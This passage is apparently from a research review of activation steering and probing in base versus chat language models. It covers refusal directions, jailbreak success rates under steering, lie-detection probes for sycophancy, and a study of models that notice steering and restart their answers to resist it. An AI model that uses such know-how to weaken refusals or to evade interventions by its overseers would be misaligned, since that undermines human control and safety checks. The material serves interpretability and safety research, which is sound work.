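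To compare their effects on behavior, they steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. The 14 specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5% in one case and fell by about 7% in the other.

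These effects are small, and the comparison used only one layer and one steering strength. It also favored the specific directions, because most of them came from factual data and the questions were factual. The specific direction for sycophancy did even worse than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, only some of which affect the answer. If so, it could help detect lies without helping to prevent them.

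### Why ordinary cosines can mislead

Ordinary cosines poorly predicted which probes would transfer. A probe for definitional truth detected empirical truth with an AUROC of 0.99, although its direction had a cosine near zero with that of the empirical-truth probe. Ying and colleagues explain that the activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can differ greatly along the other directions with little effect on how they score real activations.

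Their solution, the Mahalanobis cosine, gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose three independent coordinates have variances of 100, 0.01 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 0.1. The weighted version is 100/100.09, or 0.999, because the probes have the same weight on the only coordinate that varies much.

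In Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The weighting makes sense for reading but may not suit steering, because a steering vector can push activations in directions where they normally barely vary, and later layers may respond.

Cosines are also an unreliable guide to steering. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one task, directions from a probe-based method and from fine-tuning had cosines of only 0.01 to 0.03, although the methods tested steered behavior similarly on most tasks. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors built from different cues in Qwen 3.5 9B had higher cosines with one another, from 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them did not change the model's behavior.

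### Old directions with new effects

Post-training can also leave a direction nearly unchanged while changing its effect on the model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The paper compared Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation.

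The base model and the reasoning model were run on the same reasoning text, and a backtracking vector was built from each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. The vectors' cosine similarity was about 0.74. Steering with either vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, but not the base model. The base model's vector did not directly promote words such as "Wait", so the reasoning model's later layers must turn it into backtracking.

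This differs from refusal, where a chat model's vector works in the base model. The base versions of Gemma and Qwen already had a refusal response that the vector could trigger. In Llama, fine-tuning seems to have built the backtracking response and attached it to an existing direction. Ward and colleagues found that this direction was often active when the model did not backtrack, so it is only part of the mechanism and a poor probe.

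### Reasoning vectors transfer in part

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors instead of extracting them from activations. They kept a model's weights fixed, added one vector at each layer, and adjusted the vectors by reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers to mathematics problems. They then moved the vectors between base and chat versions. In the table, 1 means that the transferred vectors helped as much as the model's own, and 0 means that they did not help.

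| Model family | Base vectors in the chat model | Chat vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Here transfer works better from base to chat, the opposite of the pattern for refusal. Du and colleagues found that factual knowledge also transfers better from base to chat. When they copied activations for a true statement from the base model into the chat model, the chat model almost always changed its answer to match, but copying from chat to base often failed.

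One possible reason that a chat model's reasoning vectors are less useful to the base model is that the base model has more to learn. Its own vectors may have to make it work step by step and finish with a clear answer. A chat model already tends to do this, so its vectors can leave that part out.

Some of the improvement is superficial. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about 75% of the vector's gain. Sinii and colleagues therefore provide evidence that a useful vector can transfer between models, but not that the models share a single direction for reasoning.

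### What moved and what stayed

Base models also differ in how much instruction data their pre-training included. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared base and chat models' vectors for explaining things by analogy. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.94 to 0.97 in Qwen 2.5, whose pre-training included instruction data, but 0.37 to 0.66 in Gemma 2. A direction may therefore look unchanged by post-training because similar data in pre-training had already shaped it.

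The table groups the results by what post-training seems to have done. None of these studies shows post-training creating a trait direction from scratch. The clearest thing it adds is the model's response to the backtracking direction.

| Trait or property | Effect of post-training | Evidence from reading | Evidence from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple statements | Kept | Base probes read chat models about as well as the chat models' own probes (Du and colleagues) | Base directions flip answers as well as the chat models' own |
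| Evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor | Kept in function | Not tested | Base vectors still work after post-training in OLMo (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) |
| Harmfulness of a request | Rotated | Directions turn by 17 to 35 degrees with little change in AUROC (Tsatsos) | Not tested |
| Sycophantic lying | Split from other falsehoods | AUROC of ordinary truth probes falls from 0.74 to about 0.6 in Llama (Ying and colleagues) | Not compared between base and chat models |
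| Refusal | Rotated or partly newly built | Low cosine in Llama, possibly due to prompts and token positions (Du and colleagues) | Chat vectors work in two base models (Kissane and colleagues), but base vectors mostly fail in chat models |
| Backtracking | Direction kept, response newly built | Cosine of 0.74, but a poor probe (Ward and colleagues) | Both vectors work in the reasoning model and neither works in the base model |
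| Mathematical reasoning | Partly kept | Not tested | Base vectors give chat models 55 to 94% of the gain from their own (Sinii and colleagues) |

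## Does the post-training method matter?

Most chat models go through several post-training methods in a row, so comparing one with its base model cannot show what each method did. To separate them, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) to refuse harmful requests in three ways:

- SFT on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts.
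- SFT with reasoning, in which the answers first explain why a request is safe or harmful.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, as DPO does, but needs no frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

The two kinds of SFT use the same prompts. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, built by matching the safety prompts to the dataset they came from. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may come partly from the data. Qwen3 8B is also a doubtful starting point because it may already have gone through post-training. The researchers describe it as a reasoning model and had to switch its thinking mode on or off.

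The methods produced different behavior. In the table, the first figure is the share of 420 harmful requests, many of them disguised, that the model answered. The second is the share of 250 safe but alarming-sounding requests that it refused.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% / 6% | 34% / 60% | 7% / 43% | 1% / 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% / 0% | 31% / 36% | 8% / 1% | 0% / 32% |
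| Qwen3 8B | 33% / 17% | 7% / 62% | 4% / 24% | 4% / 32% |

### SFT and ORPO leave similar directions

For each model, Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each method moved the direction away from the starting model's. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.80 to 0.72.

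This is surprising, because the two kinds of SFT have the same objective and the same prompts, while ORPO differs in both. The content of the training answers seems to matter more here than the objective. The choice of test prompts explains little of the difference, since resampling them gave nearly the same directions in most layers. But the researchers used only one random seed for training, so it is unclear how much two runs of the same method would differ.

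Timing may explain part of the result. After SFT or ORPO, a model can refuse from its first word. After training on reasoning, the Gemma and Qwen models first discuss whether the request is harmful. If the directions come from the end of the prompt, as is usual for refusal, the refusal may not yet be determined there in these models. Timing probably isn't the whole explanation, because Llama's direction also differed, even though Llama sometimes refused direct harmful requests without reasoning first.

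The direction's strength, measured as the length of the difference in means relative to the average activation, also varied by layer. After SFT and ORPO, it peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and layers 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen, then declined. After SFT with reasoning, it rose gradually through both models without a sharp peak. In Gemma, however, the direction after ORPO was strongest in the late layers.

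### No method is always the easiest to steer

The researchers then steered the Gemma and Qwen models towards refusal. The table shows the share of 250 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests written to get around refusal) that succeeded, and accuracy on 200 general knowledge questions. These results are for the largest steering strength they tried, at the layers where the direction was strongest.

| Model and method | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge accuracy |
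|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma 2, SFT with reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma 2, ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3, SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3, SFT with reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

SFT with reasoning gave the most steerable version of Gemma and the least steerable version of Qwen, so these results don't support a general ranking of methods. Gemma's ORPO version had little room to improve. Steering it in the opposite direction was more useful because it cut refusals of safe requests from 31.6% to 20.4% and raised successful jailbreaks only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

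The results at the largest steering strength also understate how well steering works on Qwen. At half that strength, successful jailbreaks in the SFT version fell to 15.6% with no loss of knowledge accuracy. Qwen's ORPO version did better when the researchers chose layers by their causal effect on refusal instead of by the strength of the direction. Successful jailbreaks then fell from 18.8% to 8.4%, and accuracy barely changed.

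Steering ruined Llama's answers under every method. Knowledge accuracy fell from about 30% to 4% or less at half the steering strength that Gemma tolerated. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between the parts of the model that handle safety and knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that the steering was too strong for Llama. They did not scale their coefficients to each model's activations, which varied far more in Gemma than in Llama when Sadeghi and Becker compared them. A vector that hardly affects Gemma could therefore be large enough to disrupt Llama.

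### Three properties that no method achieved together

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a safe model should have three properties: refusal does not depend on a few components, steering towards safety preserves general ability, and small local edits can correct safety behavior. None of the three methods produced a model with all three properties.

Refusal in Llama depended heavily on one attention head after SFT, while in Gemma it was spread evenly over many components after both SFT and ORPO. The even spread may make Gemma harder to correct locally. Steering a single attention head in Gemma barely improved the SFT version and slightly increased the ORPO version's refusals of safe requests.

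This is a fair summary of nine models, but the test of local edits was weak. The researchers steered single heads in only three of them. In Llama, some answers only repeated the question even at zero steering strength, which should change nothing, so the procedure itself seems to have been at fault. The researchers also count ORPO's refusals of safe requests as a failure to preserve general ability, although steering left ORPO's knowledge accuracy intact in Gemma.

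### Refusal in the OLMo checkpoints

Released checkpoints show what happens when a developer applies several methods in sequence. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), the base version of OLMo 2 1B seldom refused harmful requests, and intervening on its estimated refusal direction had almost no effect. The base model may still have a refusal mechanism that this estimate misses, since vectors from chat models can trigger refusal in some other base models.

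A working refusal direction was present by the end of SFT, and the directions after SFT, DPO and RLVR were all closely aligned with the one in the final model. But intervening on the direction changed the refusal rate much more after DPO than after SFT.

Labunets links the direction to the way refusals begin. Suppose r is the first token of a refusal in the training data. At the last layer, the gradient of the training loss for that token is

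g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the output vector for r, and Wp is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves activations against the gradient and so towards w_r. If nearly every refusal starts with the same word, training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts the same way. More varied refusal openings can spread the representation over more dimensions.

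Measurements on the final model partly support this account. Small training steps towards refusal moved its middle-layer activations mainly along one axis, which had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. This shows how further refusal training would change the final model, but it doesn't show what happened during the original SFT.

### Why released checkpoints cannot isolate one stage

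DPO starts from the SFT checkpoint, and the two stages differ in their objective, data, optimizer settings and number of updates. The direction's greater influence after DPO could therefore come from the preference objective, the examples in the DPO data, or the additional training. To isolate the objective, researchers would have to start several runs from the same SFT checkpoint and vary only the objective.

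Even then, the result might apply only to that checkpoint. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B and trained each copy on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pre-training, about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. All the copies then went through identical SFT and DPO.

After SFT, the copy trained earlier on safety text and the copy trained earlier on ordinary web text scored within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 24 points in the safety copy and by 32 points in the web copy. Most of the safety text's protection disappeared when other web text followed it in training. The effect of DPO can therefore depend on earlier training in ways that ordinary tests of the SFT checkpoint do not detect.

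### Has a direction rotated or lost its effect?

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared several versions of DPO from the same starting point. They worked with SFT models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that DPO on open preference datasets made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Some of the preferred answers in the data complied with such requests. The researchers tried to restore refusal by changing the DPO stage in four ways:

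- Data filtering removes the examples that teach the unwanted behavior.
- Reward shaping adjusts the reward by a score for a behavior, such as the answer's projection onto a trait direction.
- Steering on the preferred answers is meant to make the model learn refusal more strongly.
- Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers is meant to let the vector account for refusals there, so that the model does not learn to avoid refusing.

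Bhalla and colleagues then applied the SFT model's refusal vector to each trained model at a range of strengths. The vector remained usable after data filtering, reward shaping and steering on the rejected answers, but lost some of its effect after steering on the preferred answers. They suspect that the preferred answers often trained the model against refusal, so it learned to work around the vector.

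An old vector can lose its effect because the direction has rotated, or because the model now responds less to the direction wherever it points. Computing a new vector from the trained model can separate these explanations, since it corrects for rotation but not for a weaker response. In a simple linear model, the effects relative to the original are

old vector: s · cos θ

new vector: s

where θ is the angle of rotation and s is the strength of the response, with s = 1 meaning no change. Suppose the old vector keeps 60% of its original effect and the new one has 75%. Then s is 0.75 and cos θ is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, which means that the direction has rotated by about 37 degrees and the response has weakened by a quarter.

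In the experiment, the new vector also lost some of its effect, but less than the old one did. This suggests that the direction rotated and that the model's response to it weakened, but a poorly estimated new vector would give the same result. All of these models went through DPO, so knowing the training objective is not enough to predict whether an old vector will still work.

### RLVR changes directions with little variance

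Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, studied the effects of RLVR in five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as mathematics, science and code. They froze each original model and trained one vector per layer to make it imitate the RLVR-trained version. The vectors were the same for every prompt and token, yet recovered more than 85% of RLVR's improvement on most tasks. The method worked much less well when the imitated model had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

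No single direction is essential to the improvement. The researchers trained further sets of vectors, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. On a science benchmark, the 1.5B model reached 67.5% accuracy with the first set and still reached 62.0% with the eighth.

The trained vectors have little of their length in the directions along which activations normally vary most. In the 10% of dimensions with the greatest variance at each layer, Cai and colleagues found only 1 to 2% of the vectors' squared length, compared with about 10% expected for a random vector. The activation changes caused by RLVR also stayed mostly outside these dimensions while training was stable. In runs that later collapsed, the share of the change inside them began to rise before the scores fell.

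This kind of change would barely affect a probe that relies mainly on high-variance directions, so the probe might keep working after RLVR. For the same reason, it could miss a new behavior that RLVR produces. Cai and colleagues did not test trait directions.

### Traits after heavy reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change a behavior that it never rewards. Lu and colleagues also trained their web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 17 points in the web copy and by 6 in the safety copy.

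They did not examine the refusal direction, so the cause is unknown. Harmful requests may activate the direction less, the direction may have rotated, or the model may respond to it less. Reading the direction before and after training would test the first possibility, and steering with the old and new vectors would help distinguish the other two.

Refusal in OLMo 2 and the persona traits in OLMo 3 remained accessible after RLVR, but those models have only 1 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. It is unclear what happens to directions for honesty, sycophancy or evaluation awareness during much longer reinforcement learning, especially when a model learns to do long tasks as an agent. Cai and colleagues also leave open whether their findings about variance apply to agent training, RLHF or open-ended writing.

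## Are chat models harder to steer than base models?

Some vectors still work after post-training. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer every post-trained version of OLMo-3 with persona vectors. But in a direct comparison of base and chat models on 60 topics, steering had almost no effect on the chat models.

### Sixty topics in four pairs of models

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 0.6B, 8B and 14B and SmolLM3 3B. They tried to make each model write about a given concept, such as carrots, golf or the color red, in response to open prompts like "Tell a story". To build the vectors, they contrasted 400 sentences about the concept with sentences about the other concepts. They tested three steering methods:

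- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference in means.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds a direction taken from a linear classifier.
- Linear AcT applies a linear map that makes the activations resemble those for text about the concept.

They compared these with a prompt such as "You are an expert of carrots" and with a short round of fine-tuning. For each combination of model, method and concept, they collected 1,000 answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on concept presence, fluency and instruction following. Human raters scored 1,188 of the answers and gave the same concept score as the judge on 992 of them. The raters agreed with the judge less often on instruction following, where the judge's scores were too high.

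In the base models, steering could add the concept to the text, but often ruined the text in the process. One SmolLM3 answer repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". In the chat models, concept scores were barely above those of the unsteered models, and most answers looked the same as without steering. Fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2, but only because the vectors had so little effect. Prompting and fine-tuning added the concept more reliably than steering and kept the text more fluent.

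Macocco and colleagues also used steering to remove toxicity from answers to prompts written to provoke it. All three steering methods worked better than prompting and fine-tuning. Chat models were still harder to steer than base models, but much easier to steer than they had been with topics, and steering usually made their answers at least slightly less toxic.

Across the three Qwen3 sizes, steering became less effective at adding concepts and removing toxicity as the models grew, while prompting for a concept worked better. The researchers suggest that larger models have stronger biases that are harder to change. They report no search over steering strengths, so this trend has the same weakness as the decline in Llama 2.

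### Analogies in seven pairs of models

Xu reached nearly the opposite conclusion when steering models to explain things by analogy. The steering vector was the difference in mean activations between prompts such as "Explain bar codes using an analogy" and prompts asking for a technical explanation. Xu added it while the models answered technical prompts, choosing the best layer for each model. A judge scored analogy quality, fluency and instruction following from 1 to 5, and Xu combined the three scores in a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply.

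Steering improved analogy quality in all seven chat models, by 0.24 to 0.85 points. Fifteen human raters saw a larger difference in a sample from three of the models: 1.32 without steering, 3.16 with steering and 3.80 when the prompt asked for an analogy. Post-training therefore doesn't make models resistant to steering in general.

Xu also extracted an analogy vector from every base model, but the Gemma base models hardly responded to it. Xu argues that the direction comes from pre-training and that instruction data trains the model to use it in its output. On this account, Qwen's base models respond better because their pre-training already included instruction data. The table gives each version's best combined score with steering and the cosine similarity between the base and chat vectors.

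| Model | Base score | Chat score | Highest cosine, any two layers | Cosine at the chat model's best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

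The scores cannot settle the question, because they measure the quality of the answer and not the change due to steering. The Gemma base models scored about 1.2 for instruction following whatever Xu did. Even with a perfect 5 for analogies and fluency, their combined score would be

3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2) = 2.43

which is lower than any of the chat models scored without steering. Nor does the 3.05 for Qwen 14B's base version show that steering worked on it, since the chat version scored 2.98 with no steering at all.

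The cosines don't support the account well either. Qwen's high values are for the best match between any layer of the base model and any layer of the chat model. At the layer where steering works best in the chat model, Qwen's base and chat vectors are no more alike than Gemma's.

How far the vector shifts a model's next-word predictions is better evidence, because measuring it doesn't require the model to follow instructions. Steering shifted the predictions of Gemma 2 9B's chat version by 0.094 (measured as KL divergence) and those of its base version by at most 0.018. But the shift in Qwen 32B's chat version was only 0.004, which Xu takes as a sign that the model already uses the direction. If that's right, we can't tell from a small shift whether a model ignores a direction or already uses it.

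### Switching between tools

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a task with a clearer score. The models had to choose a tool, such as a weather service or a calculator, by writing its name. For each tool, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of two or three requests that needed it. To switch a model from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' averages at the last layer. The table shows how often this worked on a list of 15 invented tools, judged by the first token of the name the model wrote.

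| Model | Chat | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 54% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 66% |

The chat versions were easier to steer in all five pairs. But on tool lists from an airline and a retail benchmark, the base version did better in three of ten comparisons, all with the 12B or 27B model.

Part of the chat models' advantage probably comes from being better at the task, since a steering vector can't do much to redirect a choice that the model seldom makes correctly. On a standard benchmark, Gemma 3 4B's chat version named the correct tool 92% of the time and its base version 3%. The correct tool could still be read from the base version's activations in 75% of cases, but a text encoder that saw only the request identified it in 81%, so the activations may just reflect the request's topic.

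### Does the prompt override the vector?

Macocco and colleagues observe that their chat models kept following the prompt and did not shift towards the concept when steered. Training a model to follow instructions could plausibly have this effect. But the prompt "Tell a story" leaves the topic open, so a model steered towards "carrot" could write a story about a carrot and still be following the prompt.

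The tool study also shows that a steering vector can override an explicit request. When asked to translate "hello" into French, the steered chat version of Gemma 3 4B instead called the music tool with "hello" as the song. However, the vector acted at the last layer, so no later layer could counteract it.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering with instructions added to the prompt. It included both Llama 2 7B and its chat version, but the main results cover only the chat version, so they don't directly compare the two. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, CAA raised the chat version's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.78. Steered accuracy fell to 0.64 when the prompt also told the model never to coordinate with other AI systems and always to side with humans. With the same instructions, steered accuracy stayed at 0.76 in the 13B chat model and fell from 0.54 to 0.38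 in Gemma 7B, which the paper does not label as a chat model. The instructions alone may have caused these drops, since there is no unsteered score with them in place.

A better test would be to steer one chat model towards carrots on prompts that invite the topic, prompts that leave it open and prompts that rule it out. If the prompt overrides the vector, steering should work on the first two kinds and fail on the third. If the vector is too weak, steering should have little effect on any of them. Running the chat model without its chat template would also show how much of the resistance to steering comes from the format.

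### How much room is left?

Post-training may leave a trait so strong or so weak that steering can only move it one way. Ali and colleagues used this to explain why steering Llama 2 away from refusal had a stronger effect than steering toward it.

Suppose adding a vector multiplies the odds of a refusal by 7.4, and subtracting it divides them by 7.4. A model that refuses 50% of the time would refuse 88% of the time with the vector added and 12% with it subtracted. A model that refuses 95% of the time would go up to 99% or down to 72%. In the second model, subtracting the vector appears to have more than five times the effect of adding it, although the log-odds change by 2 in every case.

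Researchers could test this by choosing prompts on which both versions show the trait equally often, steering each version in both directions, and comparing the changes in log-odds. If the difference between the versions disappears, limited room for the trait to change was the cause. Limited room can't explain the result for topics, because the base model, like the chat model, seldom mentions carrots without steering.

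### Did the settings suit only the base models?

A steering strength that works in the base model may be too weak or too strong in the chat model, so comparing them at only one strength can reverse the result. In the tool study, the base version of Gemma 3 4B looked easier to steer at a strength of 0.5, where steering switched 30% of its calls and none of the chat version's. At 0.7, steering switched 55% of calls in the base version and 95% in the chat version. The chat version also led when each was steered at its best strength, with 100% of calls switched compared with 80% in the base version.

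The layer and how the vector is built matter too. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) used vectors from linear probes to steer the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions such as anger and joy.

| Where they added the vector | Tokens used to build it | Answers with the right emotion | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | All | 70% | 1.6 |
| Layers 16 and 17 | Last only | 62% | 3.7 |
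| Layers 16 and 17 | All | 75% | 4.3 |

Macocco and colleagues used settings closer to those in the two weaker rows. They steered throughout the network instead of at one or two chosen layers, and built the CAA and ITI vectors from the last token. Using the last token can't fully explain the failures on chat models, because Linear AcT averages over all tokens and also failed on them.

Their chat models also showed no damage, which suggests that the steering was too weak and not just badly placed. The chat format may be the reason. If the last token is a marker that closes the reply, its activation may differ little between topics, which would make the resulting vector short.

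The obvious experiment is to tune the steering layer and strength separately for the base and chat versions of a model. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) already searches over layers and strengths in three chat models, and counts an answer as a success only if it is readable. Its tasks range from inserting content to changing the manner of a response. Repeating these tasks on the matching base models would provide much of the missing comparison.

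### Are topics different from traits?

Traits may be easier than topics to add without disturbing the rest of the response, because a trait such as cheerfulness can show in almost any answer, while a topic has to appear in particular words.

Comparisons with prompting fit this idea. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting works better than the paper's steering method for topics, but the steering method works better for truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), varying the strength of steering from token to token makes the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B express traits more strongly than prompting does, at the same level of coherence. But neither result shows how a base model would respond, and both come from newer methods than the ones Macocco and colleagues tested. The difference between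 toxicity and topics in their study is more direct evidence, although one task involved removing something and the other adding something.

To isolate the effect of topics, researchers would need to steer the same pairs of base and chat models toward both topics and traits, using the same method and separately tuned steering strengths. If the chat models were harder to steer only toward topics, neither steering strength nor a general tendency to follow the prompt would fully explain the difference.

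### Topics, suppressed traits and strengthened traits

In the four pairs of base and chat models that Macocco and colleagues tested, the chat models were clearly harder to steer toward topics. Whether this is due to the chat models themselves or to the experiment's settings will remain unclear until someone repeats the comparison with tuned steering strengths.

There is also weak evidence that chat models are harder to steer on traits that post-training suppresses. Toxicity was harder to reduce in chat models, but this may be because they had less of it to remove. Increasing a suppressed trait is a different test. In OLMo-3, the effect of the evil vectors rose after SFT but fell after DPO.

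Traits that post-training strengthens seem at least as easy to steer in chat models as in base models, provided the prompts leave room for the trait to change. For example, Du and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B responded much more strongly to its own refusal vector than the base version did to its own.

Base models can also respond strongly to a push towards such a trait. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines caving, in which a model gives in to a biasing cue in the prompt. One steering vector was the average activation of an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B minus that of the base model, on prompts without a cue. Adding it to the base model raised the caving rate from 0.18 to about 0.87, while a random vector had no effect. A second vector captured the effect of putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the prompt, and adding it raised the rate to between 0.53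 and 0.62. Much of the tendency to cave may therefore come with a general shift towards acting as a chat partner. Subtracting the first vector from the SFT model would test whether caving is as easy to reduce after post-training as it is to produce beforehand.

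## Do models notice steering and recover from it?

Steering might also fail because a model detects the change and counteracts it. For example, when steering pulls an answer off topic, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes abandons that answer and starts again. If stronger models do this more often, steering will become less reliable.

A steered model may detect that someone has added a vector to its activations, name the concept that the vector stands for, or return to its task while the vector is still active. These abilities are easy to confuse, but none requires the others. For example, a model could return to its task just by reading the off-topic text it has written, without detecting the vector.

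### Recovery in Llama 3.3 70B

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet. During each answer, they added the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question, such as one for cooking terms, to the model's activations. A judge model split the answer into attempts wherever the chat model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt. The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average first-attempt score of 30 out of 100. An answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

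Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers and recovered in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B each recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 answers.

In one recovery, Llama was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature about body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75, though the new attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

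The result doesn't show that size causes recovery. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate size from architecture and training, and the two Llama models also come from different releases. The researchers steered the models at different depths, 41% of the way through the 70B model and 59% of the way through the 8B model. This left about 47 later layers to correct the error in the 70B model and 13 in the 8B model. They chose the earlier point for the 70B model because recoveries were clearer there.

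The score also misses any recovery that the model doesn't show in its output. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes one such kind, in which later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards the values that ordinary text produces. On this account, steering works when it pushes the activation far enough to settle in a different region. Smaller models might correct themselves this way without writing "wait".

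### Noticing bad text and resisting the vector

To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written under steering. They gave this text to the same model without steering, as the start of its own answer. The model started over in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering active on the same questions, it started over in only 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes recovery harder.

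Another control tested whether the model resists the vector after it has started over. Once some on-topic text is on the page, a model tends to continue in the same vein, which could keep the answer on track without any resistance. The researchers compared three kinds of text written under steering, using 447 recoveries:

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer from the beginning | 8.7 |
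| Steered continuation of an on-topic passage that the model wrote without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after it started over | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by 21.8 points, while the model's own recovery raised it by 45.8, so on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from active resistance, or the correction could simply be better context than an ordinary passage. The comparison also favors the recoveries, because the researchers selected answers that had already improved, while the continuations could be good or bad.

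McKenzie and colleagues then looked for parts of the model that contribute to recovery. They found 26 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed when an answer was paired with the wrong question instead of the right one. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero gave a recovery rate of 4.2%, so the effect seems specific to these 26.

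About half of the features were as active or more active when the answer matched the question, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text. In a small check on new questions, removing the features reduced recoveries from about 12 in 239 answers to 9 in 238, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect. In Llama 3.3 70B, this instruction raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that helped stayed at about half. The instruction also had larger effects in larger models, though possibly only because they are better at following it.

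Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it start over more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to succeed. The researchers did not steer the model during this training, so it was not trained to answer well while being steered.

### Detection appears during post-training

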